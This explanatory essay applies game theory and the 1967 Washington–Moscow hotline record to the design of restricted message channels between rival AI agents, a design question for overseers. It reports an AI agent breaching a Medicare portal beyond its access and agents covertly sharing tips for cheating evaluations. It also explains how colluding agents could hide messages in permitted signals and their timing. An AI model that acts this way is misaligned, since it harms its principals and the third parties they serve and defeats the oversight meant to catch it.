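# Restricted message vocabularies between rival AI agents: allowing de-escalation without allowing collusion

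## The problem: one channel, two uses

A restricted message vocabulary is a short, fixed set of messages that rivals may send each other over a channel that carries nothing else. Governments have used such vocabularies to keep accidents from turning into fights, and regulators have limited what competing firms can signal to one another to make price-fixing harder. AI agents, which plan and act towards a goal over many steps without a person approving each one, raise both concerns. Agents working for rival states or firms may need to tell each other that something was a mistake, but they could also use the same channel to make bargains that the people behind them would never have approved.

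### A false alarm between two defenders

Suppose states A and B each run an AI agent to protect government networks. B's agent traces a piece of malware to a rented server and scans the server. One of A's systems is also hosted there, and the scan trips A's alarm. The scan looks to A's agent like preparation for an attack. Both agents are authorized to disable machines that threaten them, so if A's agent acts on its mistake, B's agent will have a real attack to respond to.

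Vincent Boulanin, Alexander Blanchard and Diego Lopes da Silva describe a similar pair in an essay for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). In their scenario, one state's offensive agent learns that more aggressive attacks get it further into a network, while the other state's defensive agent learns that active defence works better than passive. Without human oversight and some protocol for managing escalation, they argue, the two could drive each other into cyberattacks with real-world consequences, even if neither agent malfunctions.

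B's agent only needs to say that the scan was an accident and that it is withdrawing. A's agent needs to say that it is holding its fire and ask for a pause while people look at the logs. Neither message has to reveal what B was hunting or what the server does.

The two governments are the principals here (a principal is the person, firm or state an agent acts for). Both would welcome that exchange, but there are others they would not welcome. The agents might agree not to report each other's minor intrusions, which would give both agents a clean record and leave both governments worse defended. They might agree to leave each other alone and attack a third state's networks. B's agent might overlook A's spying on one ministry in return for access to another.

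A 2026 breach gives some idea of how an apology reaches the other party when no channel has been set up for it, although the parties were a company and a government agency, not two rival agents. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into an Australian Medicare statistics portal on 19 June. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August. OpenAI emailed the responsible agency on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, at an address for tip-offs from the public, and staff there first saw the message almost 36 hours later. A dedicated channel would have saved those 36 hours and perhaps some of the four weeks before them. It would not have shortened the time OpenAI took to find out what its agent had done, and an agent cannot report an accident it has not noticed. In its apology, *How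 we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI offered to work with Australia on ways for developers and governments to disclose such behaviour, including when it is unintentional.

### Two agreements to hold back

De-escalation covers the steps by which rivals in a crisis reduce the chance or scale of a clash. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025), a survey of what can go wrong when AI systems interact, notes that collusion has no universal definition but generally refers to secretive cooperation at someone else's expense. For rival agents, it is more useful to define collusion as cooperation between agents whose job is to compete or to check each other, at the expense of their principals or of third parties. This definition doesn't require secrecy, because two agents could strike a harmful bargain in permitted words on a channel that their overseers read every day.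 It doesn't require intent either, because, as the survey notes, it may be hard to say that a basic trading algorithm intends to collude at all.

A side deal is an agreement that parties make over a channel opened for another purpose. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI's agents had already turned a little-used German programming wiki into a message board for tips on cheating in their evaluations.

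The obvious precaution is to limit what the agents can write. With free-form messages, the sender chooses the wording, even if the channel limits the length. With a closed list, the designers fix every message and its meaning in advance, and the sender only picks one. In both cases the messages are usually what game theorists call cheap talk, meaning that they bind nobody and that sending them doesn't itself change the sender's payoff. An agent that sends "I am withdrawing" can still stay where it is.

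De-escalation is hard to tell apart from collusion because both are agreements to hold back. "I will leave your systems alone tonight if you leave mine alone" might end a dangerous exchange between two militaries. The same sentence might be a conspiracy to do no work if it passes between two security agents whose governments pay them to probe each other's weaknesses. The difference is who, if anyone, the agreement harms. When two states step back from a clash, both principals gain, and bystanders usually do too, but when two sellers agree not to undercut each other, their customers pay higher prices.

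*Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026), an experiment that offered AI agents a secret channel in competitive games, puts the boundary between cooperation and collusion at the shift from "We could work together" to "We could secretly work together against them". The offer described the channel as unfair to the other players. Nothing on a crisis line would carry such a label, so an overseer would have to work out from the circumstances whether anyone stood to lose. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, call this the boundary problem. Strict monitoring punishes coordination that people want, lax monitoring misses the harmful kind, and in new uses of AI there may be no record of honest competition to compare against. Participants in Foresight Institute's *Working Group 1*, a workshop on preventing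 collusion between AI systems, listed disrupting desired cooperation among the possible drawbacks of their own proposals.

### When a message can change what an agent does

Game theory seems to offer a solution, since cheap talk helps in some conflicts but not in others. Suppose the two agents each choose to hold or attack without seeing the other's choice. If both hold, each gets 4. If both attack, each gets 2. If only one attacks, it gets 3 and the other gets 0.

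If one agent estimates that the other will hold with probability *p*, holding yields 4*p* on average and attacking yields 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*. Holding is therefore at least as good when *p* is 2/3 or more. This is an assurance game, or stag hunt, in which each side prefers to hold if it expects the other to hold. It has two stable outcomes, both holding and both attacking, and fear alone can lead both agents to attack even though both would do better by holding.

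A message can move the pair from one outcome to the other if the receiver believes it. If A's agent thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that B will hold, holding is worth 2 and attacking 2.5, so it attacks. If the message "I am holding" raises that estimate to 80 per cent, holding is worth 3.2 and attacking 2.8, so it holds, even though the message is not binding and changes no payoffs.

But this works only if the receiver believes the message. An agent that has already decided to attack also gains if its rival holds, because it gets 3 instead of 2. It therefore has a reason to send the same reassuring message, and a careful receiver will allow for that.

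If the payoff for attacking alone rises from 3 to 5 and the other payoffs stay the same, attacking yields an expected 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*, while holding yields 4*p*. Attacking is better by 2 − *p*, which is never less than 1. Even an agent certain that its rival will hold gets 5 by attacking and 4 by holding. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if neither does. In a single round, no belief about the rival makes holding the better choice, so no cheap-talk message can help.

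Price-fixing has this second structure. "Hold" means keeping the price high and "attack" means undercutting, and each seller would like the other to stay expensive while it takes the customers. If crises were always assurance games and cartels always one-round prisoner's dilemmas, the designers of a channel would not need to worry about its vocabulary, because reassurance would calm a crisis and have no effect in a cartel. But some crises are not assurance games, since a surprise attack sometimes gains more than mutual restraint. The larger difficulty is that cartels are seldom one-round games, because sellers usually meet more than once.

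### What repetition does to the cartel

Suppose the payoffs are still those of the prisoner's dilemma, and that each round has a 50% chance of being followed by another, so the game lasts two rounds on average. Each seller is either conditional or aggressive. A conditional seller keeps its price high until the other undercuts it, then undercuts in every later round. An aggressive seller undercuts in every round.

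Two conditional sellers each get 4 a round, for an expected total of 8. An aggressive seller facing a conditional one gets 5 in the first round and then, on average, one more round at 2, for an expected total of 7. The conditional seller gets 0 and then 2, for an expected total of 2. Two aggressive sellers expect a total of 4 each. A seller facing a conditional one no longer gains by cheating, because 7 is less than 8, so the four totals again form an assurance game.

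| One side's payoff | Assurance game, one round | Prisoner's dilemma, one round | Prisoner's dilemma, two rounds expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold (conditionally, if play repeats) | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Attacks while the other holds | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Holds while the other attacks | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Both attack | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Belief at which holding pays | 2/3 or more | none | 2/3 or more |

A seller will join the cartel only if it believes the other will join with probability at least 2/3, the same threshold as in the one-round crisis. The threshold is 2/(2*N* − 1) for *N* expected rounds, so it falls as the relationship gets longer and is 2/7 for four expected rounds. In this example, sellers who expect to keep meeting need less reassurance to form a cartel than two strangers in a crisis need to keep the peace. Mutual aggression is also stable, so the sellers still have to move from it to the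 cartel. A message can help them do this for the same reason it helped the two cyber-defence agents. The table doesn't include the customers, who pay for the cartel's 8.

Collusion needs more than a high chance of meeting again. Idowu and colleagues list the conditions from the economics literature: a small group whose members can observe each other, high stakes with clear mutual gains, barriers to newcomers, ways for members to detect and punish cheating, and weak outside supervision. Rival AI agents on a permanent two-party channel would meet several of these from the start. Removing the channel would not guarantee competition, because the agents may be able to collude without messages. Pricing algorithms at German petrol stations appear to have raised margins through tacit collusion, by watching and responding to each other's actions, according to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*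 (2026).

### A sample list and what fits through it

If the structure of the game does not separate the two uses, the vocabulary might. The closed list below is hypothetical. Its official meanings suit the false alarm between A and B, and the last column gives one way two colluding agents could use each entry.

| Message | Official meaning | Possible use in a side deal |
|---|---|---|
| Holding | I am taking no action against you | I am keeping to our bargain |
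| Withdrawing | I am leaving the system I entered | This target, or this market, is yours |
| Accident | I did not intend my last action | Ignore that move; it was for show |
| Request pause | Let us both stop for an hour | Let us stop competing |
| Accept | I agree to the request | We have a deal |
| Refuse | I do not agree | Propose something else |
| Test | The line works | Whatever the pair has settled on |
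| Call a human | Bring a responsible person to the line | Little, since it summons a witness |

Some collusive uses stay close to the messages' official meaning. "Request pause" followed by "accept" is already a small bargain. That makes it useful in a crisis, but two competitors could also keep such a bargain at the public's expense. Other uses depend on a hidden message, which is information that a permitted message carries beyond its official meaning. The two agents need a shared code to do this, which they might bring from an earlier contact or develop over repeated exchanges.

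The amount of information a code can carry is limited by the channel's capacity, which is measured in bits. One choice among *M* messages carries at most log₂ *M* bits, so a choice among eight carries at most 3. Silence also carries information, because the receiver can notice that no message came. Counting silence as a ninth option raises the limit to log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits per slot. With one slot an hour, the channel can carry about 76 bits a day. This is far less than ordinary correspondence carries, and exactly the capacity of sixteen characters of free text that uses only the 26 letters and the space.

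Side deals can be tiny too. Two firms need only 2 bits to agree which of four markets one of them will leave alone. Using the full 76 bits would attract notice, because a log with eleven "accident" messages and no accidents would look odd to any auditor. But an agent can convey about 4.6 bits a day by sending one "test" message in whichever of the 24 hours it chooses, and its log will look like routine maintenance.

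Idowu and colleagues recommend limiting agents to task-relevant message formats and filtering free-form text, arguing that this leaves less room to set up and sustain covert coordination. They also warn that restrictions hinder legitimate cooperation, that agents may coordinate through timing or the order of their actions instead, and that an agent with few permitted messages may have trouble reporting a collusive scheme it is part of. On the illustrative list, "call a human" is the only entry an agent could use to make such a report.

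A small vocabulary alone does not prevent collusion. If the designers allowed only one yes-or-no signal a day, the two firms could still divide up their four markets in two days.

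## An arms-race model in which cheap talk helps

### How many messages a rival can believe

A short list of permitted messages may restrict honest rivals less than it seems to, because they may be unable to use a longer one credibly. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) studied a sender who has information the receiver needs, when the two want somewhat different responses to it. In every equilibrium they found, meaning a set of strategies from which neither side gains by departing alone, the sender reports only which of several ranges the true value lies in.

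In their standard example, the value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Suppose it is the damage B's scan did to A's system. B's agent wants to make a concession that exactly matches the damage, while A's agent wants a concession 0.05 larger. Each agent's loss is the square of the difference between the actual concession and the one it wants.

A's agent cannot credibly report an exact figure. If B's agent believed exact figures, A's agent would add 0.05 to each, and if B's agent subtracted 0.05 to correct for this, A's agent would add 0.10. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996), a survey of the theory, explains why coarse messages avoid this problem. When the receiver recognizes only a few claims, the next higher claim may exaggerate by more than the sender wants.

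With a bias of 0.05, at most three ranges work: 0 to 0.133, 0.133 to 0.467, and 0.467 to 1. B's agent answers each range with a concession equal to its midpoint, 0.067, 0.3 or 0.733. At damage of 0.133, A's agent would like a concession of 0.183. That is equally far from 0.067 and 0.3, so it is indifferent between the two lower claims, and with any less damage it prefers the lowest.

Each range has to be longer than the one below it by four times the bias *b*, so *N* ranges fit only if 2*bN*(*N* − 1) is less than 1. A bias of 0.01 allows up to seven ranges, and a bias of 0.1 allows up to two. At 0.25 or more there is only one, and the receiver learns nothing from the message. Crawford and Sobel also proved that the receiver does better as the two sides' preferences become more similar, provided both use the equilibrium with the most ranges.

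Fifty grades of damage would therefore be no more useful to these two agents than three, because their conflict of interest limits how many grades they can use. Two agents colluding against their principals may have very little conflict with each other, so they could use all fifty. Shortening the list can therefore restrict colluding agents more than honest rivals.

A short list of permitted messages can lead a sender to reveal information that it could withhold in a richer language. Farrell and Rabin imagine a job applicant who knows which of two tasks is worth doing, and who will earn more if the firm hires her before it learns which one. If she can only name a task, there is an equilibrium in which she names the right one. If she could say anything, she would say "I won't tell you", and they argue that the firm would understand her. Silence can serve the same purpose when messages are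 restricted, unless the rules require an answer.

### How a small risk makes everyone arm

The sender in that example has all the private information, and the receiver takes the only action. In a crisis, both sides have private information and both act. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) models two players who simultaneously decide whether to acquire new weapons.

If neither player arms, both get 0. A player that arms loses *c*, and gains *μ* if the other has not armed. A player that refrains while the other arms loses *d*. The one-round assurance game between the two cyber-defence agents has this form, with *c* = 2, *μ* = 1 and *d* = 4 after subtracting 4 from every payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, *μ* is 3, which is more than *c*.

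In the model, each player knows its own cost of arming but not its rival's. The costs are independent, and both players know how likely each value is. Every possible cost is below *d*, so any player would arm if it were certain that its rival would. Players with costs below *μ*, the committed aggressors, arm whatever they expect their rival to do. Baliga and Sjöström focus mainly on cases where such players are rare.

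Suppose costs are equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100, *d* is 200 and *μ* is about 1.17. Only 1.17% of players are committed aggressors. A player that thinks its rival will arm with probability *p* does better by arming if its cost is below *pd* + (1 − *p*)*μ*. At *p* = 1.17% that threshold is 3.5, so players with costs up to 3.5 arm as a precaution. With 3.5% of players arming, the threshold rises to 8.1. Repeating this step raises it to 17.3, 35.7, 72.1 and then past 100. The only equilibrium without communication is therefore for everyone to arm, although nearly 99% of players would rather nobody did.

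This happens whenever, for every possible cost *c*, the probability of a cost below *c* multiplied by *d* is at least *c*. Evenly spread costs always meet that condition. If low costs are rare enough, the fear stops spreading before it reaches everyone. It also fails to spread if one player's cost is common knowledge, so reliable evidence about one side's motives could substitute for cheap talk here.

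### "Hawk", "Dove" and who sends them

Baliga and Sjöström proved that the obvious code, in which players with low costs say "Hawk" and players with high costs say "Dove", leads to an arms race with certainty. Every player wants its rival to refrain, so a player that intends to arm has no reason to announce it.

Their solution divides players into three groups. Very tough players, who include all the committed aggressors, have the lowest costs and say "Dove". Fairly tough players have slightly higher costs and say "Hawk". Normal players have the highest costs and say "Dove". In the numerical example, the paper's equations give cost cutoffs of 7.5 and 20, so 7.5% of players are very tough, 12.5% are fairly tough and 80% are normal.

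If both players say "Hawk", neither arms, because both have shown that they are not committed aggressors. If one says "Hawk" and the other "Dove", both arm. If both say "Dove", normal players refrain and very tough players arm. If either sends any other message, both arm, so in this equilibrium the players say only "Hawk" or "Dove", even though they are free to use any words.

Expected payoffs for three sample players show why each group keeps to its message.

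| Cost of arming | Say "Hawk" | Say "Dove", then arm | Say "Dove", refrain if the rival also says "Dove" | No talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (very tough) | −4.4 | −4.1 | −15.6 | −5 |
| 10 (fairly tough) | −8.8 | −9.1 | −16.3 | −10 |
| 60 (normal) | −52.5 | −59.1 | −22.5 | −60 |

A very tough player says "Dove" because 80% of rivals will then leave themselves undefended, compared with 12.5% if it says "Hawk". A fairly tough player cares more about matching what its rival does, so it says "Hawk". This starts more arms races, but the player always knows what its rival will do next.

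Fairly tough players identify themselves by saying "Hawk", which also makes "Dove" more credible. The chance that a "Dove" comes from a very tough player is then 7.5 in 87.5, or 8.6%. At that risk, arming is worthwhile only for players with costs below 18.2, and every normal player's cost is above 20.

If a designer allowed only reassuring messages, this equilibrium would break down, because everyone would send the same message and fear would spread as before. The eight-message list for the two cyber-defence agents has no openly hostile message, so "refuse" or silence would have to serve as "Hawk". The designer also cannot determine what a message conveys by giving it an official meaning, since every committed aggressor sends the peaceful-sounding "Dove".

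### How far the risk falls

Baliga and Sjöström proved that a small enough *μ* can bring the chance of either side arming as close to zero as one likes. The table shows solutions to their equations for other values of *μ*, with costs still spread evenly from 0 to 100 and *d* still 200. Without talk, both sides would always arm in all four rows.

| Committed aggressors | Neither arms | One arms alone | Both arm |
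|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 96.1% | 1.9% | 2.0% |
| 0.27% | 81.3% | 8.0% | 10.7% |
| 1.17% | 65.6% | 12.0% | 22.4% |
| 3.70% | 47.1% | 8.0% | 44.9% |

Talk helps in every row, but the risk falls slowly as committed aggressors become rarer. For peace to hold 96% of the time, at most one player in 10,000 can be a committed aggressor. If more than 3.7% of players are committed aggressors, the equations have no solution in this example, so this equilibrium does not exist.

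A channel also doesn't guarantee that players will reach the better equilibrium. They can always ignore the messages, and then everyone arms. The same equations have a second solution in which, when *μ* is small, the probability that neither side arms is only about one half.

Better wording can't eliminate the middle column. Baliga and Sjöström showed that in any cheap-talk equilibrium where an arms race isn't certain, an aggressor must sometimes arm against a peaceful opponent. Preventing this would require the aggressor to reveal itself, and it does better by hiding. Their example of an insincere "Dove" is Hitler's 1935 naval accord with Britain, which limited the German fleet to 35% of the British. Churchill's proposed "naval holiday" for 1913, which Germany rejected, was a sincere one. These cases illustrate the groups in the model but do not test it.

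### When the players are unsure of something else

The result depends on what the players don't know. Baliga and Sjöström note that cheap talk cannot solve a problem caused by an imperfect warning system. Their model applies when A's agent is unsure what B wants, but not when both sides want peace and each fears that a faulty alarm will make the other attack.

Acharya and Ramsay (2013), in *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma*, examined uncertainty about conditions that both sides share. Each side receives slightly inaccurate evidence about whether the game is an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma. Two cyber-defence agents would be in this position if neither knew exactly how much a first strike could achieve against current defences. An agent may be certain that holding is the best reply to holding, and certain that its rival knows this, yet unsure whether the rival knows how certain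 the agent is. Under the paper's assumptions, doubts of this kind are enough to make both sides attack.

It is harder for talk to help the two cyber-defence agents than the players in the arms-race model. With payoffs like theirs, letting only one side speak makes no difference, however long its finite list of messages. Acharya and Ramsay proved that talk also fails when each side has two messages, if attacking alone is nearly as good as mutual restraint. If mutual restraint is worth 4 and mutual attack 2, their proof applies when attacking alone is worth more than about 3.7. For the agents in the example it is worth 3, so the proof does not settle their case. Acharya and Ramsay also left open whether richer two-way talk could work.

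It also matters who can send messages. In *The Hobbesian Trap* (2011), Baliga and Sjöström add an extremist from country A who wants A to be aggressive and knows A's cost of aggression. Some players in this version are so peaceful that they never attack, so fear doesn't drive everyone to aggression. A public provocation by the extremist frightens B, and A attacks because it expects B to attack. The extremist provokes only when doing so will change A's choice, so B also learns from the extremist's silence that A may already be aggressive. Both countries would be better off without the extremist, but neither gains by being the only one to ignore the messages. A crisis channel that outsiders could use or imitate would have the same weakness.

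### Aumann's objection

The game theorist Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that a promise to cooperate may be uninformative even in a plain assurance game, where both sides know all the payoffs. Farrell and Rabin explain the argument with two properties of messages. A message is self-committing if the sender has reason to carry it out once the receiver believes it. It is self-signalling if the sender wants the receiver to believe it only when it is true.

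When one cyber-defence agent tells the other "I am holding", the message is self-committing, meaning that the sender does best to hold if it expects to be believed. The message is not self-signalling, because an agent that means to attack also gains from being believed.

The message would pass both tests if attacking alone had a lower payoff than mutual attack, for example 1 instead of 3. An agent that planned to attack would then have no reason to reassure its target. Heavy penalties for unprovoked attacks might produce such payoffs, but Acharya and Ramsay find these payoffs hard to make sense of in their security setting.

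Lo (2007), in *Language and Coordination Games*, describes the disagreement over which properties make a statement credible. Farrell held that receivers should believe a self-committing statement, while Aumann required it to be self-signalling too. Farrell and Rabin accept that Aumann's argument has force but suspect that talk would still do a good deal to help the players coordinate. They observe that people start from the usual meaning of words and seem to lie less than theory predicts. Artificial agents may not share these habits, and even among people, the experiments in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* support Aumann.

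In the arms-race model, every player wants its rival to refrain, as Aumann supposed, but messages are still informative because some players will accept a higher risk of conflict in return for knowing what their rival will do. This doesn't require players to be honest, but it does require private costs and a "Hawk" message.

Farrell and Rabin also apply Aumann's reasoning to cartels. When one firm proposes that both restrict output until somebody cheats, it would like its rival to accept even if the proposer plans to cheat. In the two-round cartel, for example, an aggressive seller expects 7 against a conditional seller and only 4 against another aggressive one. A cartel may be able to change these payoffs by punishing cheaters. If a cheater expected less than −1 from the later rounds instead of 2, its total would fall below 4 and the invitation would become self-signalling. Farrell and Rabin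 think punishments may be severe enough in practice. Two states in a single crisis have no later rounds in which to punish a lie, so a cartel's promises may be more credible than theirs.

### What a mediator can add

A mediator can collect messages privately and pass on only part of what it learns. *Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) compares this with direct talk in a dispute where each side is either strong or weak and only that side knows which. The mediator recommends how to divide what is in dispute but cannot enforce the division, and either side can go to war instead.

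For example, suppose war destroys a fifth of the disputed prize. A strong side fighting a weak one expects three quarters of what remains, or 60% of the original prize. Equally matched sides expect 40% each. If each side has a 40% chance of being strong, the formulas of Hörner and colleagues give a 90% chance of peace with the best mediator and 86.7% with the best truthful direct talk.

Two weak sides divide the prize equally. For a strong side and a weak one, the mediator recommends a 60–40 split three quarters of the time and an equal split otherwise. If both claim to be strong, it recommends an equal split 37.5% of the time and otherwise withdraws, which leads to war. A strong side offered half knows only that its opponent is equally likely to be strong or weak, so war would bring it 50% on average and it has no reason to refuse.

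The threat of withdrawal discourages weak sides from claiming to be strong. Direct talk needs a larger threat because the opponent hears a weak side admit its weakness. When both sides claim to be strong, they therefore go to war 83.3% of the time under direct talk, compared with 62.5% under mediation.

In this example, a mediator does better than direct talk only when each side's chance of being strong is between one third and one half. Below one third, direct talk works equally well. At one half or above, an equal split always prevents war, because a strong side is too likely to face another strong side for fighting to be worthwhile. Hörner and colleagues found that a mediator also does better when war is destructive enough relative to what a strong side can gain from it.

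Hörner and colleagues argue that a mediator must be willing to walk away. If it always keeps looking for a settlement, a false claim of strength carries no risk, and mediation may do no better than direct talk. They compared mediation mainly with a single simultaneous exchange of messages, and longer conversations might narrow the gap between mediation and direct talk. They also point out that Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay found no advantage for private mediation when the sides were unsure of each other's costs of war rather than each other's strength.

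In the arms-race model, too, the players hide their costs, so a mediator who helps in disputes about strength may not help there. Baliga and Sjöström suggested in 2011 that a mediator might help when committed aggressors are too common for direct talk to work, but left the question open. A mediator designed to keep peace would not necessarily detect a side deal. Cryptographers have used intermediaries for that separate purpose, to remove hidden messages from the communications that pass through them.

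## The Washington–Moscow hotline and the US–China channel for AI incidents

The Washington–Moscow hotline, the best-known crisis channel between rivals, has no fixed list of permitted messages. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up the direct link in June 1963. They restricted its medium, users and purpose, but let their leaders write to each other in any words they chose. The messages the leaders exchanged in 1967, since declassified, include reassurance, bargaining and a threat of military action.

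### What the 1963 memorandum restricted

The idea of a Washington–Moscow hotline is older than the Cuban missile crisis. *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017) traces it to 1958, when the economist Thomas Schelling and Jess Gorkin, the editor of *Parade* magazine, suggested it to American officials. The United States formally proposed a link in April 1962 and the Soviet Union submitted a draft treaty in June, but the talks stalled.

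The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 revived proposals for a hotline, because both governments had struggled to get messages through. According to a 2024 Lawfare essay, the Soviet embassy in Washington gave its telegrams to a runner from the telegraph company. The ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, recalled that his staff could only pray the runner would not dawdle. Messages also arrived damaged. On 24 October, Under Secretary of State George Ball telephoned Defense Secretary Robert McNamara about a new letter from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of telephone conversation between McNamara and Ball, October 24*, the first two thirds were still garbled, but Ball had already judged the letter "hysterical" and concluded from its last paragraph that Khrushchev was issuing a challenge.

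American and Soviet representatives signed the memorandum in Geneva on 20 June 1963. The text, reprinted by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs as *Memorandum of understanding (with annex) regarding establishment of a direct communications link* (1970), opens by reserving the link "for use in time of emergency". According to the official history on *Hotline*, a page kept by the Federation of American Scientists, the link was for crises moving too fast for normal consultation, and other business was not to make it less effective. Each government had to keep the link working on its own territory and deliver incoming messages promptly to its head of government, but neither had to reply.

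Messages travelled by telegraph cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, according to *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*, a summary of the memorandum and its annex. A second circuit, by radio through Tangier, carried the operators' messages about running the link. Washington wrote in English and Moscow in Russian, so each end needed teleprinters for both alphabets. A 1963 press caption reproduced by the Crypto Museum describes the use of both languages as a protection against translation errors. The receiver still had to translate, but could consult the sender's exact words.

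The hotline was originally proposed as a telephone line. Simon and Simon explain that the planners preferred text because a leader on the telephone might lose his temper, phrase something badly or decide too quickly, and an interpreter might make a mistake. Written messages would give both sides time to think.

The hotline opened on 30 August 1963, and even its test messages had no fixed wording. Washington's first was the sentence about the quick brown fox, which uses every letter of the alphabet, followed by the ten digits. The operators in Moscow answered with a poetic description of the sun setting over their city.

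The two governments added satellite circuits to the hotline under a 1971 agreement and the ability to send maps and drawings under a 1984 agreement. Email, chat and video followed. But even the original teleprinters carried far more information than a closed list of messages would. An average American message in 1967 had 167 words, or about 1,000 characters at six per word, counting the space. With an alphabet of 26 letters and a space, a message of that length can hold at most about 4,800 bits, while one choice from the eight-message list for the two cyber-defence agents holds 3 bits.

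### Nineteen messages in June 1967

The hotline carried no substantive messages for almost four years, including the three weeks of rising tension before Israel went to war with its Arab neighbours on 5 June 1967. Over the next six days, President Lyndon Johnson and the Soviet premier, Aleksey Kosygin, exchanged 19 messages, none longer than 500 words.

The first message came from Kosygin and reached Washington at 7:59 a.m. on 5 June, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. The Soviet side asked more than once whether Johnson was at the machine. Johnson replied within the hour. In *Message From President Johnson to Premier Kosygin*, he wrote that great states had a duty to end the fighting quickly and promised to use all American influence to do so.

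Llewellyn Thompson, the US ambassador to Moscow, later went through the messages with Nathaniel Davis of the National Security Council staff. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* records what Thompson remembered. American operators had asked their counterparts in Moscow how to address the premier, and so Johnson's first message went to "Comrade Kosygin", although the published text of his reply opens with "Dear Mr. Kosygin". Soviet officials wondered whether the president was making fun of them. Dobrynin, who was in Moscow at the time, guessed what had happened. A closed list of messages would have prevented the mistake because it would not have included a greeting.

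The next day's exchange was a negotiation, and it went badly for Moscow. At 10:02 a.m. on 6 June, Johnson proposed that both governments support a ceasefire and a withdrawal behind the armistice lines. Kosygin took more than eight hours to answer. Meanwhile, the Soviet ambassador to the United Nations, Nikolai Fedorenko, accepted a ceasefire with no withdrawal. Johnson's advisers were surprised and delighted, and Johnson wrote back that evening to hold Moscow to those terms. Thompson thought the Americans would probably have accepted withdrawal too. Simon and Simon conclude that a hotline works less well when ordinary diplomatic channels can't keep up with it.

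The American side began only one of the exchanges, on 8 June, after Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*. The United States was sending aircraft to the scene, and Soviet commanders could have mistaken them for an intervention in the war. At 11:00 a.m., Johnson told Kosygin about the attack and where the aircraft were going. Thompson considered the message very successful and said it made a big impression on the Russians. He thought this was the right way to use the link, to keep a misunderstanding from leading to war.

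Two days later, as Israeli troops advanced in Syria, Kosygin used the link to warn that if they did not stop within hours, the Soviet Union would act on its own. He said it was ready to take steps "including military" and might clash with the United States. The message left Moscow at 8:48 a.m. Washington time and arrived four minutes later. The State Department's *Six Days of War, June 5–10, 1967* shows that a translator had a rough English version at 9:00 and that Johnson had it at 9:05. On 8 June, a similar translation had not been ready until 40 minutes after transmission, according to the timings in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Lyndon Johnson Administration*, a reprint of official documents.

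Thompson checked the Russian text to make sure that the word "military" was really there. Some of those present feared that a polite answer would look like backing down, but Johnson sent a calm one over the link at 9:30. He also sent a warning by moving the US Sixth Fleet. CIA director Richard Helms later described the meeting to Harold Saunders, a National Security Council official. According to Saunders's *Memorandum for the Record*, McNamara suggested turning the fleet towards the eastern Mediterranean, and Helms pointed out that Soviet submarines would report the turn to Moscow at once. Johnson then gave the order.

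Johnson's advisers could not tell from the hotline messages how far the Israelis had advanced in Syria, or whether Moscow had asked the Syrians to stop fighting. They learned from a televised meeting of the UN Security Council that Israel would accept the UN's ceasefire arrangements, and the tension eased as the fighting ended.

Johnson later told Kosygin that their correspondence had helped. Simon and Simon, however, call the hotline a poor channel for crisis negotiations and find that Moscow used it much more broadly than its founders intended, as one diplomatic tool among many. Historians still disagree about whether the Soviet leadership was working for peace that June, and Simon and Simon find some support for both views in the messages. Even with the full texts, scholars can't be sure how sincere the sender was, as the theory of cheap talk would predict.

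A closed list would have worked much better for some of this correspondence than for the rest. The table matches four of the messages with the nearest entry on the two cyber-defence agents' list.

| Message in June 1967 | Nearest entry | What the entry leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Kosygin asks whether Johnson is at the machine | Call a human | Which human |
| Johnson proposes a ceasefire and withdrawal | Request pause | Who should stop, and where their armies should go |
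| Johnson explains the flight to the *Liberty* | Holding | The ship, the aircraft and the reason for the flight |
| Kosygin threatens military steps | None | The whole message |

The *Liberty* message is the one a designer would most want to keep. "Holding" would not have been enough, because Soviet officers who could see aircraft taking off needed to know where the aircraft were going and why. A fixed form with blanks for the place, the forces and the purpose could have conveyed this, and navies and nuclear powers have since agreed on signals and notification formats roughly like it.

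It is less clear that a designer should exclude threats like Kosygin's. If he had been unable to send one, he could still have moved ships or troops, as Johnson did, and such moves are easier to misread than words. In the arms-race model, too, talk helped only because players could send a hostile message as well as a peaceful one. But Kosygin's threat did not reduce anyone's uncertainty about what he would do. Johnson's advisers debated whether he meant to send forces or was only testing the United States.

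The two governments used the link again in the Middle East war of 1973, according to *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*. That case is less informative because, when Simon and Simon wrote, the 1967 messages were the only hotline correspondence scholars could readily access. Simon and Simon counted 11 known episodes of use during the Cold War.

### Other countries' wars

The link appealed to leaders partly because it was private. They could discuss their differences without the rhetoric they used in public, but their allies could not follow the discussion, even though much of the 1967 correspondence was about a war in which neither superpower was fighting. Johnson's proposal for a withdrawal, for example, concerned the positions of other countries' armies.

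The threat of 10 June also led the United States to put pressure on an ally. Early in the meeting about the threat, Under Secretary of State Nicholas Katzenbach left to summon the Israeli ambassador and press Israel to accept a ceasefire. The fighting stopped before Israeli forces reached Damascus. Thompson recalled that some senior American officials later wondered whether they should have let the Israelis go on, although nobody had raised this in the meeting.

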